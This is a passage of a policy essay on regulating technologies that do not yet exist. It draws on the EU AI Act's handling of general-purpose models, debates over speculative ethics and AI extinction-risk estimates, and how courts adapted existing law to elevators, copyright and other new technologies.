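# Making policy for technologies that do not yet exist: the limits of foresight and the case for learning from failure

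## Setting rules for a technology before it is understood

A hypothetical technology is one that nobody has built yet, or a much more capable form of one that people already use. Legislators who want rules for it have to guess what it will look like and how people will use it. They can guess wrong even when an early version is already on sale, as happened with the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024 after three years of drafting.

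### The redesign of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021, divided the uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The level determined the rules, which ranged from an outright ban to no obligations. Recital 32 of the preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, classed stand-alone software as high-risk if its "intended purpose" threatened health, safety or fundamental rights and people used it in one of several areas listed in advance. This class included programs that rank job applicants or rate a borrower's credit.

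This was a reasonable picture of AI as people discussed it at the time. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace it to the controversies of the late 2010s over statistical tools that each did one job. Their leading example is COMPAS, a program that estimated whether an American defendant would reoffend. The legal model came from product safety. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that this model had worked well for toasters and toys, which have narrow and stable purposes.

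The drafters expected the technology to change. They attached a list of AI techniques to the legal definition and gave the Commission the power to update that list, and a European Parliament summary described the result as a "single future-proof definition of AI". They had prepared for new techniques and for new entries on the list of risky uses, but not for a system with no particular use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators. People could use it for tasks as different as writing a poem and asking about a rash. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, called the proposed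 Act a poor fit for foundation models, the large models behind such products, because users can adapt them to many purposes, each with its own risks.

The Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, argued over the remedy through 2023 and reached agreement in December after a 36-hour negotiation. They added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, Chapter V. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) that legislators did this because nobody could place such models in a single risk category. The older scheme stayed alongside the new chapter. Under Article 25 of the adopted text, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the full duties of a provider.

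The Commission could arguably have foreseen this problem, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its draft. Boine and Rolnick attribute the oversight to path dependence, because the Commission kept to the approach it had fixed in a White Paper of February 2020. Others noticed the gap fairly soon. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report from November 2021, already describes a new title on general-purpose AI.

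The governments struggled to agree on whether the law should cover general-purpose AI systems. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), by the digital policy group Open Future, describes a text that left these systems out unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes the reverse proposal, made six months later. By 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, the governments had adopted a common position that covered general-purpose systems. They left the details to a later act, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Council of EU* (2022). The text had been under negotiation for a year and a half, so ChatGPT can have had very little influence on it.

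The European Commission built its AI law around a mistaken idea of the form AI would take, even though contrary evidence was available at the time. The release of ChatGPT meant that legislators could no longer postpone the problem, and it made them much more ambitious about solving it.

The case also provides little evidence of how well a legislature repairs a rule that is already in force. The Act was still a draft, which no company had spent money on complying with and no court had interpreted, so it was about as easy to change as a law can be. If the EU had finished a year earlier, the result would have depended on whether the Slovenian or the French wording had won. Legislators were also responding to a popular product and to worries about it, not to an observed failure, meaning a recorded harm or near miss that an existing rule had not prevented or handled well. Adding a new chapter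 does not prove that the chapter is good, and the EU has since amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### Four claims inside one argument

Anyone who argues for a rule on a hypothetical technology makes four claims, usually without separating them: that the technology will exist, that it will take a certain form, that it will affect people in certain ways, and that the rule would improve the outcome.

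People can correctly predict that a technology will spread but be wrong about its form or how it will be used. In 2021 the European Commission was right that AI would spread through hiring, credit and public services, but wrong about the form of the systems that would soon matter most. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, recalls that many people expected the Internet's effects on democracy to be only good, and that state and private actors later used it to reduce democratic freedoms. Those optimists were right that the Internet would exist and about roughly what it was, but wrong about what people would do with it.

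The fourth claim can fail, or at least remain open, even when everyone agrees on the other three. By late 2023 general-purpose AI existed, and both EU legislators were working on rules for it. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note, the officials who chaired the talks observed that the two sides seemed to share the same concerns, yet the two had written different rules. The governments wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements afterwards. The Parliament wanted duties on the underlying models before anyone built them into a product, and it wrote those duties into the law itself.

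The four claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Engineers can help judge whether a device is feasible and what form it might take. Its effects on people depend on prices, habits and the behaviour of rivals, and engineers have no special knowledge of these. Whether a rule would help depends on how firms and officials respond to it. People often offer good evidence that a device is feasible (machines are improving quickly, say) and then treat that evidence as if it also established that a rule would help.

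AI makes the separation harder to keep because it is both an existing technology and a hypothetical one. It is already in very wide use, with a record of benefits and harms that anyone can study, but its more capable forms are still hypothetical. EU legislators had to write rules for both at once. The 2023 negotiating note defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model was presumed to have them if its developer used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it. These terms were a draft, which also gave the Commission the power to change the threshold as hardware and methods improved. But a definition of this kind covers models that nobody has trained yet, based on what people know about existing ones. Someone who says that AI is dangerous, or that it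 is harmless, may be reporting on existing models or guessing about future ones, and it is worth asking which.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the basic difficulty of regulating a new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology early on, but they cannot yet predict how it will affect society. By the time they can see its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

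He gave several reasons why mature technologies resist change, among them entrenched positions, competition, lead times and scale. A firm that has trained its staff and built its factories around one design, for example, will defend that design. If it alone gives up a profitable feature, it loses customers to rivals that keep theirs. If a plant takes ten years to plan and build, its successors may be half finished before anyone finds the fault in the first. When units are very large, few are built, so there are few chances to learn and each mistake is expensive.

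Collingridge thought that people should keep their decisions corrigible rather than try to predict better. They could then find errors quickly and correct them easily.

Both halves of the dilemma describe tendencies, and the AI Act departs somewhat from each. GPT-3 provided some of the relevant knowledge early, and there was still time to rewrite the law when the wider public caught up. The dilemma does not specify how much time passes between learning what a technology does and losing the ability to change it. That interval may be decades for one technology and very short for another, and much of the disagreement about AI is about how long it will be.

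Four terms describe the choices that follow from the dilemma. An ex ante rule applies before harm occurs, such as a ban on selling a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. An ex post rule applies after harm occurs, such as a requirement that a manufacturer pay for a house that its faulty heater burned down. Lock-in occurs when a technology or a rule becomes too hard to change because much depends on it. For example, a country can't easily change the width of its railway tracks once all its trains are built to fit them. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, such as the extinction of a species.

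Legislators who choose an ex ante rule need to know a good deal about a technology when the least is known about it. Ex post rules let them wait for evidence, but by then the technology may be too entrenched to change easily or may have caused harm that compensation cannot repair. Most laws combine the two approaches. The adopted AI Act, for example, requires importers to check that a high-risk system has passed its conformity assessment before it reaches the market, and requires organisations that use such a system to immediately report any serious incident they identify.

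Rules, like technologies, can become locked in. Demos Helsinki lists regulation, norms and market positions among the places where early choices become hard to change. Boine and Rolnick saw an early form of this in the AI Act, where an idea from a White Paper persisted despite evidence against it, even before the Act was binding. An early rule can therefore create its own version of the dilemma. If it rests on a wrong guess, companies may have organised themselves around it by the time anyone discovers the mistake.

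### Four positions and what divides them

Four positions recur in arguments about how to respond. Their defenders agree on more than their disputes suggest, and the same person may hold one position on driverless cars and another on engineered viruses.

Those sceptical of speculation argue that conclusions about technologies that do not yet exist rest on too many guesses to justify new rules. They would keep existing rules, observe how they fail, and revise them accordingly.

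Those who would rely on existing law argue that liability, consumer protection and similar laws already cover new technologies, because they apply to conduct and harm more than to particular machines. They would let courts and regulators adapt these laws case by case, and ask for a new statute only where someone can show a gap.

Advocates of rules designed to be revised accept that legislators will sometimes have to act early and will often be wrong. They want every such rule to come with ways to correct it, including a person assigned to monitor its results and a procedure for changing its text.

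Those who favor setting rules before the first failure reply that some harms are too large or too permanent to serve as lessons. In those cases they would accept an imperfect rule, since the harm may occur before better evidence is available.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact, one of which is how reliable foresight is. If informed people can usually predict what form a technology will take and what it will do, the sceptics' main premise is wrong. If they usually cannot, early rules will often address the wrong thing, as the Commission's did in 2021. Foresight may well be more reliable for some of the four claims than for others, since a forecaster can have a good record of predicting what engineers will build and a poor record of predicting what the public will do with it.

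Learning from failure works when the early failures are small, visible, similar to the later ones, and appear while people can still repair them. It works badly when damage builds up unseen for years, or when the first clear sign is a disaster. People who want to act before a technology's first failure need only show that the warning would come too late for that technology, not that foresight is good in general.

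The remaining question is whether institutions revise their rules after a failure. Sceptics and advocates of revision both need them to, since both accept that today's rules will be partly wrong. The AI Act gives a rough idea of the pace to expect under good conditions. Legislators had an open draft and enormous public attention, and they had already been discussing general-purpose AI for a year. The obligations on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT.

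## Why conclusions about unbuilt technologies are weak

Much of the criticism of how people argue about hypothetical technologies dates from the 2000s and concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the molecular scale. Some promoters expected nanotechnology to bring indefinitely long lives, machines that read minds and global abundance, and philosophers began to discuss whether these things would be right or wrong. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, thought much of that discussion was a mistake, whichever side people took.

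### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) breaks the typical argument into three steps. The speaker first says that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's thoughts. The speaker then discusses the resulting loss of privacy as though the machines were on their way. Finally, the speaker demands action now, because otherwise society will be unprepared when they arrive. By this point the speaker is assuming that the machines will be built, without having offered any evidence that they will.

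Nordmann accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. He objects to a shortened version of this argument, in which anyone who doubts that research will defeat ageing becomes an accomplice to murder. That wording is his own and he attributes it to no one, though he quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who sees "no difference" between saving a life through medicine and saving it by defeating ageing.

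Extrapolating from past progress makes it easy to forget that a conclusion about a future technology is conditional. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, totally paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen at 40 bits a minute, about five letters, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. At a similar rate of progress, the minutes added, such patients might communicate at close to the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann's main objection is that these figures measured how fast patients could pick out letters through training and concentration. Engineers could keep improving that device for years without showing that a machine can read the content of a thought.

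Nordmann also objects to shifting the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann took this to mean that everyone must take seriously anything that nobody can rule out. His objection is logically sound, since the list of things nobody can rule out is endless. But Bostrom's sentence was a poor example, because by 2026 few people who follow the field would call it far-fetched.

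Nordmann thinks many of these arguments confuse what is physically possible (what the laws of nature allow) with what is technically possible (what people can actually build). *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting with him, quotes his protest that a citizen is "overtaxed" if he has to prepare for everything that is physically possible.

Nordmann cites global warming as an example of this kind of reasoning done properly. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. The forecast did not depend on any new invention or scientific breakthrough. He also accepts thought experiments, because a philosopher can learn something from imagining a brain in a vat without expecting one to exist.

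### What the speculation displaces

Nordmann says that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the present. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that ethics was lagging behind nanoscience. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip (2009) argue in *Mind the gap revisited* that a good deal of this work had gone too far ahead of the science. Ethicists were discussing implants that might one day read thoughts, but gave much less attention to deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease. The treatment uses electrodes and can also alter a patient's mood or even personality. Ethicists had also mostly overlooked remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

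The editors of a book on nanoethics defended speculation by arguing that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the value of other work the same people could have done. They also describe a loop in which the most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate, and the debate then makes the promises look more credible.

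In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann later added the case of fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was old, and he thinks it surprised policymakers because they expected future energy to come from the latest science.

The evidence that speculation draws attention away from existing problems is thin. Nordmann and Rip give examples of neglect, but they don't show that speculation caused it, or that the people writing about mind-reading would otherwise have written about Parkinson's patients. Their figures suggest that the supply of ethical attention can grow very quickly when a subject becomes exciting. The argument is stronger for a legislature, which has a fixed number of sitting days and a small staff. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same argument about AI, claiming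 that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that people can already observe. One could check whether that is true of a particular parliament by looking at its agenda.

### Where errors enter

Even a conclusion that is explicitly conditional can be weak, because the harm often depends on details of a design that does not exist yet. Brey (2012) points out that in fundamental research there may be no knowledge at all of the devices that will result, so ethical reflection on their consequences "may be wholly speculative". With brain implants, for example, a machine that reads thoughts would call for a different kind of privacy law from one that detects only anger or sexual arousal, which two ethicists cited by Nordmann thought might be rather easy to build. Nordmann and Rip add that the brain adapts to an implant and that other regions may take over the functions it affects, so nobody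 can predict how the device will perform without understanding the brain and the implant together.

An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School concludes that examples of idealised technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. That is a little too strict, since some advice, such as asking makers to keep records of accidents, holds for almost any design. The conclusion is still a fair warning against writing technical requirements for a machine that nobody has designed.

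The philosopher of science Karl Popper described a more general obstacle in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. An essay on Mises Wire identifies the second premise as the key step. The usual case for it is that anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery today would already have made it.

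Popper was attacking grand theories of history, and his argument has limits when applied to policy. It rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people can still guess that some discovery will come or work out what existing knowledge makes possible. The growth of knowledge also strongly influences history without completely controlling it. The argument is therefore strongest when a technology depends on several discoveries that have not yet been made. Predicting a cheaper battery takes less foreknowledge than predicting a mind-reading machine, which according to Nordmann and Rip would need rapid progress in linguistics and cognitive psychology, where progress tends to be slow. The argument applies to pessimists and optimists alike, because nobody can say in advance what engineers will learn about making a dangerous machine safe.

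Forecasters also tend to change one thing and assume everything else stays the same. In the introduction to *Future Imperfect*, Friedman (2008) recalls a cabinet member's warning that in a century or so someone would turn the key in a car's ignition and nothing would happen because the petrol had run out. Friedman, an economist who taught a law school seminar on future technologies, points out that the price of petrol would rise slowly as it ran short, so drivers would have years to change their habits. He adds that people are unlikely to be starting petrol engines with keys a century from now.

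Insurers, courts, customers and criminals adjust to a new technology as it arrives, and their adjustments can make it safer or more dangerous than anyone expected. People's values change as well. Nordmann argues that people who have grown up with a technology will judge it differently from those who only imagine it, so people today who decide on their behalf act rather like overbearing parents. He takes this too far when he calls it incoherent to anticipate such a future at all. People in the past could have known that their grandchildren would not want to breathe poisonous air, even if they could not imagine much else about them.

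The last difficulty is that nothing corrects a bad argument about the distant future. An engineer who miscalculates the load on a beam will see it bend, but someone who miscalculates the effects of molecular factories may retire before anyone can check. Nordmann and Rip note that there is little incentive, and almost no institution, to hold people to account for their claims about nanotechnology. Popper, quoted by Farnam Street, made the related point that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, does not help anyone foresee the butterfly. A naturalist who has seen many caterpillars can foresee it easily. A new technology often has no earlier examples to compare it with, so an argument about it can survive for years because it is vivid or because influential people repeat it.

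### Probabilities of catastrophe

Some people try to make their speculation more rigorous by assigning probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject this approach for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

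Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests also help physicists work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no comparable theory of either.

That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and trained forecasters with strong records tried to persuade each other. The figures below are both groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

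| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' upper figure is at least a hundred times the forecasters' lower figure, and the organisers reported that few people changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records are a poor guide to whose estimates of rare risks to trust. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so vastly overstates the rarest risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G misstates only about one in a hundred. On the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, the average gap between the two is of the order of 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. Distinguishing a gap that small from luck takes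 about a hundred million predictions. On the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that F and G predict different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the same calculation on the logarithmic score gives roughly a hundred thousand. A test made up only of rare events would be quicker still. Suppose G assigns 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that result would be about 5%, so G's estimates would start to look too high. But the test would be informative about AI only if the 300 events resembled an AI catastrophe closely enough for skill to carry over, and nobody has such a collection. The main obstacle is this missing reference class, and the scoring rules matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

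They also think the published numbers are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs. They mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but set them aside because they hold that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This principle concerns the legitimate use of state power, and a reader can accept it without concluding that the risk is low.

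One reader, commenting on the essay, asked whether the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about hypothetical technology, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. Another reader supported them by comparing AI with an asteroid. We can ask what would happen if nobody did anything about an asteroid, but the reader argued that AI has no such baseline, because the companies that build it also work to make it controllable as part of making a product people want.

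An imprecise probability estimate can still be useful if the decision does not depend on its exact value. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, observed that such probabilities matter only for particular decisions. A precaution that costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000 units is worth buying if the loss is more than 0.1% likely, so an AI expert who estimates 0.25% and another who estimates 12% should agree to buy it. If it costs 50 units, the threshold is 5%, and their disagreement becomes important. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a halt to AI development than against a modest research budget. They make a similar point when they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

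### The arithmetic of long arguments

Suppose that a proposed ban will do good only if five things hold: someone builds the technology, it takes the expected form, people use it in the expected way, that use causes serious harm, and the ban prevents the harm. Give each step a probability of 0.8, assuming that the steps before it have come true. The probability that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

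A person who finds every step likely should therefore think the whole story is twice as likely to be false as true. Listeners tend to miss this because they hear the steps one at a time and agree with each.

The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If each of the five probabilities could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the product could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.59. A 1.5-fold range for each step thus becomes a more than sevenfold range for the product. The extremes arise only if all five estimates err in the same direction, which is quite likely when one enthusiastic or gloomy person supplies them all.

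In his contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied this kind of reasoning to the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, and his best estimate was about 1.6%. He warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude, because a few combinations of high values pull the average up. The average does then describe the typical case poorly, but it is usually the right figure for deciding whether to take a precaution. Someone who thinks probabilities of 0.08 and 0.59 are equally likely to be right should act as if the probability were about 0.34.

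The multiplication can also make a risk look smaller than it is. A harm may come about in more than one way. If there are two independent routes to it, each with a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (0.67 × 0.67) ≈ 0.55.

The increase is smaller if the routes share steps. If both depend on the same first three steps, the total probability is about 0.45. But anyone who describes a single route in detail and multiplies the probabilities of its steps has left out all the other routes.

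The overall probability also depends on how many steps the author divides the story into. Someone who describes the same events in ten steps instead of five, and again gives each a probability of 0.8, gets 0.11 instead of 0.33. Each of the smaller steps should have received about 0.89. People often forget to raise their estimates when they add steps. They also forget that later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened, since a machine that works and sells cheaply will probably find users.

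The more ways a technology could cause harm, the more likely it is that something will go wrong, but it remains unclear which way the harm will happen. A rule written for one kind of harm may do nothing about another, much as the first draft of the AI Act made no provision for general-purpose models. Policymakers should therefore usually be more confident that a technology will cause problems than that any specific remedy will work.

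### The defence of speculation

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that asking whether a scenario is too speculative distracts from what matters, which is how much good people can do by thinking about it. That depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm has an expected harm of 10 units, which is more than a certain harm of 5 units. Roache warned that a ban on speculative topics would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

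This answers anyone who would ignore a scenario merely because it is unlikely. It is less effective when nobody can tell whether the chance is 1% or one in a million, because the expected loss could then be 10 or 0.001 and the comparison has no clear result. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if the imagined loss is vast enough, even a tiny probability outweighs every ordinary concern, as in Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. A government can't use such a method to choose among possible disasters, because it ranks first whichever one someone has imagined as largest. Some advocates of early action rely on a separate argument, that irreversible harm deserves special treatment.

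In a footnote to his later paper, Nordmann replies to Roache that she counts thought experiments as speculative ethics, whereas he was criticising only people who treat an imagined world as something to prepare for. Both allow people to imagine strange futures, so they disagree only about whether the results should influence what anyone does now.

Ethical judgements about a future technology depend on assumptions about that future. Armin Grunwald, who writes on the ethics and assessment of technology, wants people to examine first how much anyone knows about those assumptions. Where the knowledge is poor, he would call their work explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. Its purpose is to clarify concepts and find out which questions matter. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a paper mainly about information technology, similarly argues that speculation can reveal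 values people would otherwise overlook and let them raise questions nobody had voiced.

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, argues that Nordmann's criticism fits only one kind of thinking about the future, the kind that seeks knowledge of what may come. Urueña distinguishes four approaches, including prediction and a critical approach in which a wide range of people ask whether somebody's vision is plausible and whether they want it. The critical approach tests the promises that Nordmann complained about, so Urueña thinks Nordmann's worries are a reason to do more of it. That seems right, but it depends on who chooses the visions and the participants. If the promoters do, the exercise may have the effect that Nordmann feared.

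Friedman makes the most practical case for scenarios. His book *Future Imperfect* discusses many possible revolutions, from cheap surveillance to life extension, and treats the future as radically uncertain. In an online draft of the book, he admits that any one of them may turn out to be "a wet firecracker". But he thinks people who have worked out how to adapt to ten possible revolutions will have a head start on the eleventh, which nobody foresaw. The benefit would come from learning how laws and institutions depend on technology. For example, someone who has listed the privacy rules that work only because surveillance is expensive can use that list whatever device eventually makes it cheap.

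Friedman gives no evidence that people who have practised on ten scenarios do better on the eleventh, and practice on the wrong ten might make them slower to notice the eleventh. Nordmann approves of a more modest kind of rehearsal, such as firefighters training for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power plant. They do not need a theory of the future to do this, because versions of such accidents have already happened. This kind of training has better support, but it offers little help with harms that have no precedent, which are the ones Friedman's training is aimed at.

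An interest in scenarios does not commit anyone to early rules. Friedman, for example, speculates keenly about the future but largely shares the sceptics' distrust of new restrictions. The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that "there are no brakes available", and that the interesting question is how to adapt. He was more worried that governments would respond wrongly and do damage.

### Doubt about reassuring forecasts

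Friedman's remark about brakes is a confident claim about how governments and inventors will behave, and every objection Nordmann raised against the visionaries applies to it. Nordmann made such claims too. He expected gloves that record hand movements to reach the market long before any useful brain implant, and wrote that implants for enhancing healthy people appeared "doomed from the start" for both economic and technical reasons. He may prove right, but he had to guess at designs, prices and tastes, as the enthusiasts did. A forecast that a technology will never work, or that the market will deal with its side effects, needs the same support as a forecast of disaster.

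The sceptics are nevertheless right that the possibility of a technology is a poor reason to legislate, and that a detailed rule needs more evidence than a general worry does. But it doesn't follow that the worry is false. An estimate of 0.33 with a wide margin of error is weak support for a ban that would be expensive if mistaken, though it may be ample reason to pay someone to find out whether the first step in the argument is true.

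The case for keeping existing rules in the meantime therefore depends on those rules working tolerably well for whatever technologies arrive. Doubt about foresight cannot establish that they will, because this is also a prediction. People can check part of it now by looking at how courts and regulators have handled machines that lawmakers never imagined.

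## Letting existing law adapt case by case

Passenger elevators spread through American cities in the second half of the nineteenth century, before legislators had written any rules for them. When people fell down shafts, they sued, and judges applied the same duty of reasonable care that they applied to hazards such as haystacks and factory floors. In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that this is usually the best way to govern a new technology. He thinks general law should deal with it first, and legislators should add to that law only rarely and modestly.

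The best-known statement of this view is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), a talk by a federal appeals judge at a conference on internet law. Easterbrook recalled a dean who was proud that his law school offered no course on "The Law of the Horse". Courts have decided many cases about people who sold horses, raced them or got kicked by them, but a student learns more from the general law of contracts and injuries than from a collection of horse cases. Easterbrook thought much the same was true of the internet. He added that lawyers' predictions about technology were very likely to be false, and he called his own "worthless".

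He mostly advised doing nothing, or continuing to apply existing property law. But he wanted some changes, such as clearer rights in internet addresses, because at the time anyone could claim a politician's name as an address and post a satire there. Since legislators might easily give a right to the wrong party, he wanted the first assignment to be easy to reverse. Collingridge had recommended much the same in his call for corrigible decisions.

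Easterbrook also complained that the law had not yet adapted to the photocopier. In 1975 the Supreme Court split evenly over whether researchers could freely copy journal articles, and in 1995 a divided appeals court ruled against a company whose researchers had done so. He took this as a reason not to write special rules for computers. It is also a reason for caution about his own method, since twenty years of lawsuits had not produced a clear rule for a very common practice.

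### From an injury to a rule

Case-by-case adaptation begins when someone is hurt. That person has to find an existing rule and argue that it covers what happened. A judge compares the new facts with earlier cases, then extends the rule or refuses to. If a higher court agrees, the decision becomes a precedent that lower courts must follow. Legislators can then write a statute to cover whatever the courts have not.

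Elevators went through all of these steps. In New York in 1880, a man who had fallen into a shaft argued that an elevator in a commercial building was in itself a nuisance. The court disagreed, and he also lost his negligence claim because nobody could show why the shaft door was open. By 1905 a lawyer named James Avery Webb had published two editions of a treatise on elevator cases. Owners had to take reasonable care, and an owner who had followed trade custom could still be held liable.

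By 1905 legislators had also begun to pass elevator statutes, some of which required safety clutches and automatic doors. A 1901 Minnesota law required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. In 1919 New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Dickinson presents these laws as a cautionary tale, and some look silly. But he gives no accident figures from before and after, so readers can't tell whether the laws on clutches and doors saved lives.

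One of his own cases also shows a gap in the general law. In 1895 a Wisconsin court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. The law did adapt, but decades too late to help that plaintiff. Judges gradually abandoned the contract requirement, and in the middle of the twentieth century they began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

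Most of Dickinson's other historical cases concern media. The Catholic Church at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art", then demanded prior approval of new books and drew up a list of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers because copies of a pamphlet had already spread by the time officials could punish anyone. In 1954 American senators investigated whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid regulation. These cases show that authorities can overreact when a new medium frightens them. But because they concern censorship and were picked because they look bad in hindsight, they are weak evidence about how often early safety rules for machines have been mistakes.

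### How technology disturbs a rule

Friedman, who recommends rehearsing for many possible futures, is less confident that old rules are enough. Friedman's 2002 essay *Does Technology Require New Law?* lists three ways technology disturbs the law. It can make a rule easier or harder to break or enforce. It can change the facts that justified the rule. It can also undermine facts that a legal category depends on, making it unclear whether a new thing belongs in that category.

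Before 1891 American law gave British authors no copyright, yet some of them earned more in the United States than at home. Printers set type by hand, so the authorised publisher could sell the book for a while before a pirate had an edition ready. By the time a pirate competed, the publisher had recovered its fixed costs and could issue a cheap "fighting edition" that left the pirate with a loss. Photographic reproduction ended this advantage by letting pirates copy the finished pages, so authors needed legal protection much more than before.

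Cassettes, disks and computer networks later made copying so cheap that copyright holders could no longer enforce the law against individuals. Search engines partly offset this by making some violations easier to find. Courts also disagreed about whether copyright, which covered "writings", protected a program burned into a chip, since no human being was meant to read it. Judges who thought it did not could rely on a 1908 decision about the paper rolls that operate a player piano. Congress settled the matter in 1980 by amending the law to cover software.

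Friedman points out that the need for new law depends on how broadly the old law is stated. A court could resolve every dispute about surrogate birth by saying that a child's parents are whoever would serve the child's interests best. It would never need another rule, but nobody could predict its decisions. More specific rules rely on facts that technology can change, such as the woman who gives birth also being the genetic mother. In 1993 California's highest court ruled in such a case that the mother was the woman who had intended to raise the child. This was a new rule made by judges, so the claim that existing law is enough is partly a claim about who should make new rules.

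In *Living with Change*, a chapter of *Future Imperfect*, Friedman (2008) suggests that when technology makes a law hard to enforce, people may do better to stop enforcing it and pursue its purpose by other means.

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change. Courts are much better at solving some of them than others. One kind, which judges routinely resolve, is uncertainty about how an old rule applies, such as whether data stored on a computer can count as a written will.

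An old rule may also cover too much or too little. When genetic testing arrived, some groups worried that existing laws did not stop employers and insurers from discriminating against people with a high risk of disease. A judge can stretch a rule somewhat, but can't easily protect a group that the wording leaves out. A rule can also become obsolete because its premise no longer holds. The presumption that a mother's husband is the father of her child made more sense when nobody could test paternity.

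Finally, a technology may need special rules, such as traffic laws and technical standards. Lawsuits are a poor way to make these rules, since drivers need to know which side of the road to use before a collision happens. Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, also notes that many inventions cause no legal problems; the electric can opener, for example, required no new law.

### The case against special statutes

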